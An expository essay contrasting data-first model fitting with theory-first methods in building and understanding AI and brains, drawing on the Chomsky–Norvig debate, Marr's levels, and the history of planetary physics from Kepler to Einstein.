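# Theory-first and data-first methods in building AI: fitting models to brain data compared with theory and experiment as in physics

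## The two methods and the dispute between them

Researchers try to understand intelligence, or to build machines that have it, in two broad ways. Data-first researchers collect many observations of a system's inputs and outputs and fit a flexible statistical model to them, assuming little about how the system works. Theory-first researchers propose principles, derive predictions from them, and test the predictions by experiment, as physicists do. Both methods need data, but theory-first researchers use it mainly to find out whether an idea is wrong, rather than to shape a model.

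Linguists and psychologists have argued over the two methods since the middle of the twentieth century. The argument has recently moved into brain science, where recording equipment now yields enough data to fit very large models. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) discuss two foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The two appeared back to back in *Nature*. One is a model of the mouse visual cortex, fitted to large-scale recordings of nerve cell activity. The other, Centaur, predicts the choices people make in psychology experiments. Both predict very well, and Serre and Pavlick ask what mechanisms, if any, such models capture.

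### A box with ten switches

A much simpler system shows how the methods differ. Suppose a sealed box has ten switches and one lamp on its outside. Each switch is either up or down, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, and the lamp is either on or off in each. A data-first investigator watches people use the box for some weeks, records each setting they use and whether the lamp is on, and fits a model to the log. The result is an input-output model, which maps switch settings to lamp states regardless of what happens inside the box. The mechanism is the wires and contacts that light the lamp.

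In a held-out test, the investigator fits the model to four fifths of the log and counts how often it correctly predicts the remaining fifth. A model that has only memorised chance patterns in the cases used for fitting will do poorly. But the held-out cases come from the same log. Suppose that nobody who used the box ever touched the tenth switch, so it always stayed down. Then the whole log, including the held-out part, contains at most 512 different settings, however long it runs. The test space, meaning all the cases in which the model is supposed to hold, observed or not, contains 1,024 settings.

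A theory-first investigator reads a page of the log and guesses at a circuit. Perhaps moving any switch reverses the lamp, as with a staircase light that can be controlled from either floor. If the lamp is off when all the switches are down, this guess implies that it is on exactly when an odd number of switches are up. The guess also implies that moving the one switch nobody has touched will reverse the lamp, so the investigator moves it. If the lamp doesn't change, that single test has refuted the guess. If it does change, the guess has survived a test it could easily have failed.

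Suppose the guess is right. The log has no data on the effect of the tenth switch, so a model that ignores that switch can fit the log perfectly. The model is right in all 512 settings with the switch down but wrong in all 512 with it up, because moving the switch always reverses the lamp. Its held-out score is 100 percent, but its score over the whole test space is 50 percent, the level expected from chance.

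The example favors the theory-first method. Staircase lights are familiar, so their wiring is easy to guess, but nobody has an equally familiar circuit to propose for a brain. A data-first investigator could also ask for a log in which people move every switch. The successful press also doesn't show what is in the box. A chip that stored a list of all 1,024 settings would light the lamp in exactly the same cases as the staircase wiring. To tell the two apart, someone has to open the box, cut a wire, or measure something the on-off record leaves out, such as a delay.

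### Prediction, explanation and Marr's levels

A theory here is a set of claims about what a system consists of or what principles govern it, from which predictions follow for both recorded and unrecorded cases. People expect a theory to explain as well as predict, but it is possible to predict something without explaining it. Thompson, in *Towards a common theory of explanation for artificial and biological intelligence*, repeats a standard example from philosophy, in which a falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Thompson also gives an example closer to scientific practice, in which a fitted formula predicted well beyond its data without explaining them. Johann Balmer found by trial and error a formula for the four visible lines in the light of hydrogen. In modern notation the wavelengths are λ = B·n²/(n² − 4), with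 B about 364.5 nanometres and n equal to 3, 4, 5 and 6. Larger values of n correctly gave further lines, outside the visible range, that Balmer had not used to fit the formula. But no term in the formula had a physical meaning, and the formula did not explain why hydrogen emits those lines and no others.

Some neuroscientists say this is not much of a defect. Thompson cites the physicist Ilya Nemenman, who holds that a good model predicts new data and experiments with as few parameters as possible, whether or not its parts correspond to anything in the brain. Jonas Kubilius, a vision scientist, also puts predictive power first but sees no reason to expect that a good model of the brain will have few parameters.

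Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, describes what goes missing. Neuroscientists often build encoding models, which have the form

neural response = f(external state).

Chirimuuta examines input-output models of single nerve cells and groups of them. With the older, roughly linear models of visual cells, a scientist could see without calculating that more light on the excitatory part of a cell's field of view would raise the predicted response. Following the philosopher Henk de Regt, Chirimuuta counts a theory as intelligible if its users can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. An oracle that returned correct predictions and nothing else would fail that standard. From case studies of the motor cortex and the visual system, Chirimuuta concludes that artificial neural networks predict responses far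 better than the older models but contribute less to understanding. This conclusion is about models of what neurons compute, not every use of machine learning in neuroscience.

"Understanding" is still a vague word. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can understand any machine that processes information, and he used a supermarket cash register to explain them.

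The top level is the task, meaning what the machine computes and why that computation is appropriate. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not affect the total, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr points out that these conditions together define addition, so mathematics can explain why the register adds without any look inside the machine.

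The middle level is the procedure, which consists of a way of representing the numbers, such as Arabic numerals, and a method for working on them, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. Different procedures can perform the same task. The bottom level is the physical implementation. A child with a pencil and a machine made of wires can follow the same procedure. Marr mentions a program for noughts and crosses that two engineers built out of wooden construction toys.

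Marr thought that the level of the task mattered most and that his colleagues neglected it. He wrote that studying perception through neurons alone was like studying bird flight through feathers alone, without aerodynamics. He also complained that early artificial intelligence researchers mistook a working program for a theory of the task, although often the only way to learn whether the program could handle a given case was to run it. The choice of three levels is partly a convenience. Marr and Poggio had earlier counted four in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, separating the commitment to particular mechanisms from the hardware. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, later added learning and evolution above the other levels. He reasoned that someone who knows how a system learns to recognise objects can reproduce the ability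 in a machine without knowing what procedure the machine ends up using, a point that bears directly on the data-first method. Poggio reports that some researchers therefore consider an account of the learning a sufficient explanation, but he holds that full understanding requires all the levels.

### Chomsky's argument

Marr's example of a true theory at the level of the task was the linguist Noam Chomsky's grammar, and Chomsky became the best-known critic of the data-first method. In an October 2010 lecture, he said that nobody looks for the laws of motion by filming falling leaves and running statistics on the films. The linguist Mark Liberman quotes the lecture in *Straw men and Bee Science*, a 2011 post on the blog Language Log. At a 2011 symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the turn towards statistical learning. According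 to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, Chomsky answered that computational cognitive science had adopted a notion of success that was new in the history of science, "approximating unanalyzed data".

The fullest version is in an interview by Katz (2012), *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*. Chomsky imagines abolishing the physics department and feeding endless video recordings of what happens outside the window to the biggest and fastest computer available. Statistical analysis would then predict what happens there next much better than the physics department ever could. Physicists study balls on frictionless planes, which do not exist, and cannot say where the next leaf will land. If science aims to match the record, the statistical method does better, but it would not provide the kind of understanding that the sciences have sought since Galileo.

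The example rests on a view about causes. Many influences together produce what happens outside a window, and a recording contains them all mixed together. A model scored against the recording has to match that mixture. Chomsky would instead look for a few principles that govern the core of the system, treat everything else as interference, and add the interference back later if anyone wants a closer approximation. His example from language is "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim." English speakers connect "instinctively" with "swim", although "fly" is nearer and would make better sense. Finding the nearest verb is the easier computation, but according to Chomsky, languages never use it. He infers that the mind's grammar works on sentence structure, not word order. That sentence would hardly ever appear in a collection of ordinary speech, so a linguist has to make it up to test the two rules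 against each other, just as the investigator has to move the tenth switch.

Chomsky objected to statistical work that takes no account of the structure of language, not to statistics as such. At the symposium he described how infants might find words in a stream of speech. In the 1950s he had assumed that a word ends where the next sound becomes hard to predict. The linguist Charles Yang later showed that this method, applied to English, finds syllables instead. Yang got much better results when he added the constraint that each word has one main stress.

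Chomsky also admitted that experiments mislead when nobody knows what to look for. Around 1640 an experimenter dried and weighed some earth, planted a willow branch in it, watered the tree as it grew, and then found that the dried earth weighed the same as before. The conclusion that water can turn into living matter satisfied scientists for decades. The experiment was careful, but no one yet knew that plants take in part of the air. A contrived experiment depends on some idea of which variables matter, and by his own account that idea is still pre-Galilean in the study of the mind.

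Chomsky's window example shows that good forecasts alone would not amount to a principle. But because he stipulates that the computer delivers only forecasts, the example leaves open whether someone could extract a principle from such a model. Chomsky also contrasted statistical guessing about tomorrow's weather with what meteorologists do, which is to try to understand how weather works. Serre and Pavlick report that weather models built by machine learning now forecast storms days ahead about as accurately as the best physics-based systems.

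### The replies of Liberman and Norvig

Liberman, who had studied under Chomsky, noticed that the argument joins two claims that need not go together. The first is that scientists should aim for explanation and not settle for prediction. The second is that their method should be contrived experiments, far removed from natural conditions, rather than large bodies of observation. Liberman accepts that explanation is the key motive of science and that abstraction is often essential, but he objects to turning this into a general distrust of observation.

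Liberman takes his evidence from Chomsky's own example. Chomsky had said that nobody would study bee communication by filming swarms and analysing the films, since bee scientists perform intricate experiments. But Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bees, began that work because he doubted a laboratory scientist who had used elaborate apparatus and concluded that bees were colour-blind. Von Frisch knew from the field how bees respond to bright flowers. His student Martin Lindauer recorded everything a single bee did on each of the 25 days of its life. In 2005 a team attached radar transponders to bees to measure how well they follow the directions in another bee's dance. The team tracked only 17 foragers, and Liberman suspects that bee scientists would have liked thousands.

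The history of bee science is good evidence against the strong form of the claim about method. Scientists learned a great deal from watching animals in natural conditions, and too little data held them back. It is weaker evidence for the data-first method as defined above. Lindauer kept his sheets to find out how a hive divides its work, and the radar team measured flights that von Frisch had already described in his theory of the dance. In Liberman's own account, explanations prompted the observations, and observations then corrected the explanations. *Data-Intensive Experimental Linguistics* (2010) similarly describes computational linguistics as a field that collects large amounts of data and also tests its predictions rigorously by experiment. The size of a data set is therefore not enough to tell which method a researcher is following.

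Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, replied to the symposium remarks at length. Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, agrees that success in engineering is not the measure of science, but counts it as evidence that something in a model is right. He also denies that there is a clean line between theories and fitted models. Newton's law of gravitation,

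F = G·m₁·m₂/r²,

contains a constant G whose value physicists had to estimate from measurements, so in Norvig's terms it is a trained model. What Chomsky dislikes, he suggests, is the number of fitted values. A model that gives the probability of each word from the two words before it, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needs 10¹⁵ of them.

The comparison holds, but the difference in the number of adjustable values matters more than Norvig allows. Once physicists have determined G from one pair of masses, the law of gravitation predicts the force between every other pair at every distance, and measuring any of those forces could prove the law wrong. The model has 10¹⁵ adjustable values, so most of what it predicts depends on which data its makers happened to have.

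Norvig is more persuasive on the facts of language. In 1957 Chomsky argued that probability could not account for grammar, using two sentences that no English speaker had met before: the grammatical "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse. The computer scientist Fernando Pereira later fitted a simple statistical model to newspaper text and found that it gave the grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model and books printed before 1955, and still found a factor of about 10,000. He concedes another of Chomsky's objections, that a model that looks back over a fixed number of words cannot match "she" with "fiddles" when enough repetitions of "ever" separate them. But he answers that this rules out only one family of probabilistic models.

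Simple rules can also be wrong. Norvig checked the spelling rule "I before E except after C" against a trillion words of English. "I before E" alone is right about 79 percent of the time, and adding "except after C" lowers that to about 75 percent. A table of all four-letter sequences would be much more accurate, though Norvig grants that it would give no concise insight into how spelling works.

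Norvig gives the example of United States Supreme Court justices who each shake hands with every other justice when they meet. For n justices, the number of handshakes is n(n − 1)/2. One could instead print a table of the answers for every n from 0 to 9. Norvig regards the formula and the table as the same theory because they agree on every case that can arise in a court of nine. But he considers the formula more useful if the court gains a tenth justice, since it gives 45 handshakes for ten justices, whereas the table stops at nine. The formula still works for a larger court because each pair still shakes hands once. Whether the two are the same theory therefore depends on the range of cases considered.

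Norvig thinks the real disagreement is between two cultures of statistics that the statistician Leo Breiman described in 2001. Data modellers assume that nature follows some fairly simple form, such as a straight line, and estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modellers use whatever complex function predicts new cases well, and do not expect its form to match nature's. Breiman's objection to the data modellers also applies to the theory-first method. If the assumed form is wrong, their conclusions describe the model and not the world, and several different forms often fit about equally well. Norvig sides with Breiman, but he says that algorithmic modelling describes what happens without explaining why. He therefore does not dispute Chomsky's distinction about the goal of science, only how much it matters.

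### The engineering case for data

Engineers also preferred data because it worked. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Pereira (2009) summarised an article written with Norvig and Alon Halevy as a call to stop aiming for extremely elegant theories and embrace complexity. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws on the history of AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in their knowledge of the problem, which helped for a while but then held them back, and general methods that exploited growing computing power overtook this approach. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning, and advises researchers to build systems that can discover as people do instead of systems that contain what people have discovered. His claim is about performance, and he does not offer it as an explanation of minds, whose contents he considers hopelessly complex.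 Search in chess and self-play in Go generate new positions from known rules, so these cases support the use of computation more than fitting recorded data. The speech and vision cases are closer to the data-first method.

In the newest version of the engineering case, *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes training foundation models on recordings of human brain activity alongside the usual text and images. B(t) is the activity of a person's brain over time, A(t) is what the person observably does, and B*(t) is the part of B(t) that scanners and electrodes can record. Since voluntary actions originate in the brain, Donoso treats A(t), which includes text, as a projection of B(t). Donoso hypothesises that B*(t) includes parts of B(t) that never show up in behaviour, and that a model could learn from them. Because recordings are scarce and expensive, Donoso, who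 works at a neurotechnology company, would reserve them for selected training steps, such as teaching a model which answers people value or how they reason through a problem.

Brain recordings would give researchers more data about each case they observe, but would not by themselves add cases that no one recorded. Serre and Pavlick also warn that a network that closely matches the brain but that nobody understands would replace one black box with another of comparable complexity.

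The dispute depends on three questions that evidence can help answer. Can researchers arrive at a validated theory of intelligence by fitting models to recorded data? Would the method of physics, which has mostly been applied to simpler systems, work for brains and learning machines? And what can researchers using either method conclude when they have observed only part of the test space?

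## How physics has moved from observation to confirmed theory

Physicists have not always put theory first, although people who want theory to lead the study of the mind, including Chomsky, usually point to physics as their example. The best-documented case, the study of planetary motion, began with a large body of observations.

### From Tycho's observations to Newton's law

In the late sixteenth century the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent decades measuring the positions of the planets without a telescope, to within about two arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). After Tycho's death in 1601, Johannes Kepler took over the records and tried to fit an orbit to the observations of Mars. A model built on a circular orbit missed some of them by eight arcminutes. Nobody would have noticed an error of that size in older, rougher records, but Kepler knew that Tycho's were more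 accurate, so he gave up the circle. After years of calculation he settled on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. In 1619 he added what is now called his third law, which says that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. For example, Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to complete an orbit, and 5.2³ and 11.86² are both about 141.

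Kepler's laws summarised the motion of six planets. In 1687 Isaac Newton proposed that every body attracts every other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The third law follows in a few lines if the orbit is a circle. A planet of mass m moving at speed v in a circle of radius r needs an inward force of mv²/r to keep it from flying off. If the gravity of the Sun, with mass M, supplies that force, then

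GMm/r² = mv²/r.

The planet's mass cancels. The speed is the circumference divided by the period, v = 2πr/T, and substituting this gives

T² = (4π²/GM)·r³.

The factor in front of r³ contains only the Sun's mass and constants, so it is the same for every planet.

The ellipse takes more work. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, start from the fact that a planet's energy and angular momentum stay constant. They write u for 1/r and φ for the angle the planet has travelled round the Sun, and arrive at

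d²u/dφ² + u = 1/p,

where p is a constant for each orbit. The solution is 1/r = (1 + e·cos φ)/p. If e is between 0 and 1, this is Kepler's ellipse. If e is 1 or more, the path never closes, and the body passes the Sun once and leaves, as some comets do.

Kepler had no observations of such paths to fit, and his laws do not cover them. Newton's law also applies to bodies that do not orbit the Sun. With the Earth's mass in place of the Sun's, the formula for T gives about 27 days for the Moon and one day for a satellite 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre. The law also explains the tides, which arise because the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side. This difference falls off with the cube of the distance. The Sun pulls on the Earth about 180 times as hard as the Moon does, but it is so far away that the tides it raises are less than half as large. This result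 could not be derived from Kepler's laws, because they do not include mass.

Newton's law of gravitation slightly contradicts Kepler's laws, because the planets attract one another and so none of them moves in an exact ellipse. Astronomers could therefore calculate how far each planet should stray from Kepler's orbit and check whether it strayed that far.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus was straying from its expected path in a way the known planets could not explain. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, quoted by Berche and Medina, listed the guesses of the time: the resistance of a thin medium in space, a large unseen moon, an unknown planet, or a failure of the law of gravitation at great distances from the Sun. Le Verrier kept the law and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. His letter reached Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September 1846.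 That night Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, compared the sky with a new star chart and found an object missing from the chart. The object was Neptune, and it lay less than one degree from the predicted place, according to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017).

Le Verrier had the orbit wrong, though. According to the astronomer Davor Krajnović's *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016), Le Verrier's planet was on average 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and took 217 years to complete an orbit, whereas Neptune is 30 times as far and takes 165 years. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a happy accident, but Krajnović disagrees. A heavy planet far away can disturb Uranus much as a lighter, nearer one does, so the observations could not fix both the mass and the distance. Le Verrier's planet was about twice as heavy as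 Neptune, and its elongated orbit came close to Neptune's path in the years when Neptune was affecting Uranus most. Galle could therefore use the calculation to find Neptune that autumn, but it would have been a poor guide a century later.

Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. Berche and Medina reproduce the astronomer Gerald Clemence's accounting of this movement as seen from the Earth.

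| Cause | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Slow turning of the Earth's axis, which shifts the reference point | 5,025.6 |
| Pull of the other planets | 531.5 |
| Slight flattening of the Sun | 0.01 |
| Total explained by Newton's theory | 5,557.2 |
| Observed | 5,599.7 |
| Left over | 42.6 |

In 1859 Le Verrier put the unexplained part of Mercury's perihelion shift at 38 arcseconds, and in 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised it to 42.95, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*. As he had with Uranus, Le Verrier proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. When an amateur astronomer reported a dark object crossing the face of the Sun, Le Verrier announced that it was the missing planet and named it Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades but never found it. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that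 a single planet would need 1.6 times Mercury's mass to explain the whole effect, and people could probably have seen a planet that size since antiquity.

Others tried to change the law instead. The astronomer Asaph Hall showed that Mercury's orbit would come out right if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. But the same exponent spoiled the calculations for other planets. In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the effect from his new theory of gravity, general relativity. The extra advance in each orbit is

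Δφ = 6πGM/(c²·a(1 − e²)),

where c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit and e describes how elongated it is. Astronomers and physicists had already measured every quantity on the right. For Mercury the formula gives 43 arcseconds a century.

Le Verrier explained anomalies in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury in the same way, by proposing an unseen planet whose properties he could choose to fit the anomaly. Astronomers learned that Neptune was real and Vulcan was not only by looking for them. It was reasonable to keep Newton's law for more than fifty years after they knew about Mercury's anomaly, since keeping it had recently led them to Neptune.

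### Severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory gains credit only by passing tests it could easily have failed, which he called severe tests. Mayo (2025) makes this idea more exact in *Severe Testing*, where data support a hypothesis if they agree with it and if the hypothesis would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. This criterion measures how thoroughly a claim has been tested, not how probable the claim is.

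The search for Neptune was a severe test in this sense. If no planet had been disturbing Uranus, Galle would almost certainly have found nothing new near the predicted place. Even an undiscovered planet unrelated to Uranus's motion would have had only about one chance in 180 of lying within a degree of that place along the planets' common path. The English mathematician John Couch Adams had also calculated a position, but he did not publish it, and his estimates were spread over some 20 degrees. Finding a planet somewhere in that range would have been much weaker evidence. The sighting of Vulcan was weaker still, because observers can mistake small sunspots for planets, so such reports were likely whether or not Vulcan existed.

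Mercury is a harder case. Astronomers had known the figure of 43 arcseconds for decades, so Einstein did not predict it in the ordinary sense. The agreement is impressive because general relativity has no constant that Einstein could have adjusted to match it. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes a 1913 manuscript in which Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tried the calculation with an earlier draft of the theory. Their first answer was over 1,800 arcseconds, because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy. The correct answer for the draft theory was 18, which still did not match the observed 43.

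By Popper's rule, Einstein should then have given up the draft theory. He said nothing about the result and kept working on the theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn think this was rational. If the theory had implied 1,800 arcseconds, it could not have been saved, but if it implied only 18, something else might have been causing the rest. Einstein later listed the 18 arcseconds among his reasons for abandoning the draft. Mercury's motion therefore had some influence on which theory he kept, so the final theory's agreement with it is slightly weaker evidence than a correct prediction of something nobody yet knew, such as the bending of starlight that British astronomers measured during an eclipse in 1919.

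Better measurements have since made the Mercury test stricter, because Einstein's theory predicts a specific number. In 1915 he compared his 43 arcseconds with an observed value of 45, give or take 5. Clemence's later figure was 42.6, give or take about 0.9, and the theory still agrees with it. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, argued that in psychology better data usually makes a test easier to pass, because theories there tend to predict only a direction, for example that one group will score higher than another. Two groups of people are almost never exactly equal on anything, so with enough data a researcher will nearly always find some difference, and a worthless theory has about an even chance of having predicted its direction. Meehl and the psychologist David Lykken looked at 45 miscellaneous facts about more than 55,000 Minnesota school students, including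 birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, and found statistically significant relationships in 91 percent of the pairs.

A hypothesis can fit the evidence far better than its rival without having passed a severe test. In an example Mayo discusses, one white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black. The same swan is infinitely better evidence for the claim that 90 percent of swans are white than for the refuted claim, even though nobody has checked whether the true figure is 90 percent or 30 percent. Similarly, a fitted model that beats its only rival may still be badly wrong.

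### Fits that came before theories

Kepler's laws are an example of a fit that succeeded before it was explained. Kepler began his career, however, with a theory that failed. In 1596 he proposed that the distances between the planets followed from nesting the five regular solids, such as the cube and the pyramid, inside one another. He had much more success fitting curves to Tycho's records, and a physical idea guided that work. He believed that the Sun physically drives the planets round, so he measured their motion from the Sun, whereas Copernicus had used a point some distance from it.

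Once someone has identified which quantities to compare, much of the remaining work can be reduced to routine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON, a program from the early decades of AI that searched tables of measurements for ratios and products that stay constant. It found the forms of several known laws this way. Given a table of planetary distances and periods, such a search only has to find that r³/T² is the same for every planet.

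Balmer's formula for the lines of hydrogen waited 28 years for a theory. In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr derived it from a model of the atom in which the electron can have only certain energies. In his version the formula reads

1/λ = R·(1/2² − 1/n²),

and R is no longer a fitted number. Bohr calculated it from the electron's mass and charge, the speed of light and Planck's constant. Replacing the 2 with another whole number gave other series of hydrogen lines. The model also implied that helium atoms stripped of one electron should give lines of the same pattern with R four times as large. The measured ratio was 4.0016, and Bohr showed that the small excess was due to the greater weight of the helium nucleus.

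The Titius–Bode rule never acquired a theory of this kind. It was an eighteenth-century formula for the distances of the planets from the Sun, a = 0.4 + 0.3·2ⁿ, where the Earth's distance is 1 and n goes up by one from each planet to the next. The rule fit Uranus and the asteroids, which were discovered after it was proposed. Le Verrier and Adams both used it for their first guess at Neptune's distance, but it gives 38.8, and the true distance is 30.1. Balmer's formula and the Titius–Bode rule had both passed tests on new cases, but without a theory behind either, scientists had little basis for predicting which would keep working.

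Some schemes fit well because they are flexible. In the second century the astronomer Ptolemy described each planet as moving on a small circle, or epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger one. A modern mathematician would write the planet's position as a sum of rotating arrows,

z(t) = a₁e^{iω₁t} + a₂e^{iω₂t} + …,

with one term for each circle. With enough terms, this sum can come as close as anyone likes to almost any smooth repeating path. An astronomer who may keep adding circles can therefore fit whatever the planets do, and the fit is no evidence that the circles exist. Newton's law, by contrast, excludes nearly all of those paths for a single planet going round the Sun. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes laws and symmetries in general as pruning away large regions of possible outcomes.

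Ptolemy himself used only a few circles, and his scheme could fail on quantities he had not fitted. His model of the Moon gave its position in the sky fairly well, but it also implied that the Moon's distance changes by a factor of nearly two. The Moon would then sometimes look almost twice as wide as at other times, and anyone can see that it does not.

### What made the method work

Few systems can be isolated as well as the solar system, which makes it unusually convenient to study. The planets move through nearly empty space, and the Sun has more than 99.8 percent of the total mass, so Newton could treat each planet as if it were alone with the Sun. His successors could then add the pulls of the other planets as small corrections. Together, those pulls turn Mercury's orbit by only about a seventh of a degree per century.

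Very few variables affect a planet's orbit. Its temperature and chemistry have almost no effect, and even its mass cancels out of the calculation. Newton also didn't need to know what the planets are like inside, because they are tiny compared with the distances between them. Physicists call this a separation of scales, and it also lets an engineer calculate the flow of water in a pipe without knowing the shape of a water molecule.

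Symmetries reduce the number of possible laws. A symmetry is a change that leaves the behaviour of a system the same, such as rotating the whole system or starting it a day later. If the Sun pulls equally in all directions, a planet's angular momentum stays constant, and if the law of gravity does not change over time, the planet's energy stays constant too. The derivation of the planet's elliptical orbit begins from these two facts.

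Physicists can also usually repeat an intervention as often as they like. Astronomers could not move a planet, but they could observe its repeated orbits, and the same laws hold for objects that people can move. Galileo rolled balls down slopes, and in 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between lead balls.

Physicists have more trouble when these conditions fail. Newton's law of gravity applies to three stars of similar mass just as it does to a planet and the Sun. But no simple general formula gives the stars' paths, and tiny errors in their starting positions can grow until long-range prediction becomes impossible.

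### Many parameters, few combinations

A brain or a cell has far more working parts than the solar system, and a realistic model of either may need dozens or thousands of adjustable numbers. The physicist James Sethna and his collaborators have found that the behaviour of such models often depends on only a few combinations of those numbers. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) reviews this work.

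Their simplest example is radioactive decay. Suppose a sample contains two substances that decay at unknown rates θ₁ and θ₂, and an experimenter can measure only the total:

y(t) = e^{−θ₁t} + e^{−θ₂t}.

At early times this is approximately 2 − (θ₁ + θ₂)t. Raising one rate and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the total almost unchanged, so the measurements determine the sum of the two rates well but their difference poorly. Le Verrier had the same difficulty separating Neptune's mass from its distance.

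For larger models, the group calculates how much each prediction yᵢ changes when each parameter changes, and collects the results in a table called the Fisher information matrix. When every measurement is equally noisy, its entries are

g_{μν} = Σᵢ (∂yᵢ/∂θ_μ)(∂yᵢ/∂θ_ν).

The eigenvectors of this matrix are combinations of parameters, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the predictions respond to its combination. The group calls a combination stiff if the predictions respond strongly to it and sloppy if they hardly respond. In models from many fields, when the combinations are ranked from stiffest to sloppiest, each affects the predictions less than the one before by a roughly constant factor. In the examples in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013), an experimenter might need ten billion times as much data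 to measure one of the sloppiest combinations as to measure the stiffest.

Machta and colleagues show how this pattern arises in a model of diffusion, in which particles hop at random along a line. A simpler example has two hopping rules. Under one, a particle moves one place left or right at each step, with equal chances. Under the other, it stays put three quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two places left or right, again with equal chances. The rules give quite different results after one step, but after 100 steps both have spread the particles into almost the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 places. In the group's model, seven parameters describe the hopping, and all seven matter equally after one step. Later, only three combinations matter much: the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift, and how fast they spread. These are the quantities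 in the ordinary diffusion equation.

The same approach can simplify a complex biological model. Transtrum and colleagues started with a model of how cells respond to a growth factor, which had 29 equations and 48 parameters. By repeatedly removing the sloppiest combination of parameters, they reduced it to 6 equations and 12 parameters. The smaller model fitted the same data and made the same predictions, and one of its parameters combines seven of the originals. *Invariance before structure* (2026) extends the idea to artificial neural networks and suggests that it explains why differently built networks tend to develop similar internal representations.

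These results support both sides of the dispute. They suggest why simple theories of complicated systems are possible, and why a scientist can find one without knowing every detail. But they also mean that a model can predict well even when its details are wrong. Transtrum and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe such a model as in effect interpolating between observed cases. It remains reliable in a new case only if that case depends on the same stiff combinations of parameters. If a drug or an injury makes a sloppy combination important, a model that fitted all the earlier data may fail without warning.

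The pattern also depends on how people observe the system. Machta and colleagues found it in the diffusion model only when they observed the system after many steps, and they don't expect it in experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time. They traced the pattern in physics to the gap between the scale of the parts and the scale of the observations, but they say many other sciences have no such clear gap.

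### Krioukov's argument and the reply from statistical physics

The physicist Dmitri Krioukov, in *Brain theory* (2014), argues that students of the brain lack the starting point that physicists have. For the fundamental forces, physicists first identify the symmetries of a system. They then choose a quantity, called the action, that those symmetries leave unchanged, usually the simplest one available. For a particle moving along a line, the action is

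S = ∫ (½mv² − V(x)) dt,

where V is the potential energy. The particle follows the path for which small changes make no difference to S, to a first approximation, and from this condition one can derive Newton's equation, ma = −dV/dx. The same recipe, with other symmetries, gives the laws of electromagnetism and general relativity. For complex systems, Krioukov writes, there is "no even remote analogy" of this theory.

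Krioukov thinks researchers have turned to data partly for this reason, and that many now compete to predict things people already know. He also points to mathematical results by Houman Owhadi and colleagues, who showed that conclusions drawn from a slightly wrong statistical model can be wrong by any amount. Those results concern the worst case, so they do not show that a typical model leads to wrong conclusions.

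Krioukov's argument is about the present state of the science, and he does not conclude that a theory of the brain is impossible. He notes that the theory of gravity took some 24 centuries to develop and looked simple only afterwards. He thinks brain researchers are at "a rather Ptolemaic stage" and still waiting for their Copernicus.

Physicists have theories of systems with enormous numbers of parts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, too many to follow individually, but its pressure depends on little more than the temperature and the number of molecules. Statistical physics explains this, and also why a magnet and a boiling liquid, which are very different at the level of atoms, behave alike near certain critical temperatures. In *Perspectives on theory at the interface of physics and biology*, Bialek (2015) is optimistic that theory in the physicist's sense is possible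 in biology too, based on successes with particular biological phenomena. Bialek acknowledges that many people take the diversity of life as proof that it is impossible.

The reply shows that having many parts is not itself an obstacle, but it is less convincing when the parts differ from one another. Molecules of the same gas are interchangeable, whereas nerve cells come in many types and each has its own connections. Transtrum and colleagues admit that networks in living cells are especially hard to simplify because they are so uneven and lack symmetry. Their growth-factor model shows that such networks can sometimes be simplified. But they started with 29 equations for reactions that biochemists had already written down, and no one has a comparable set of equations for a brain.

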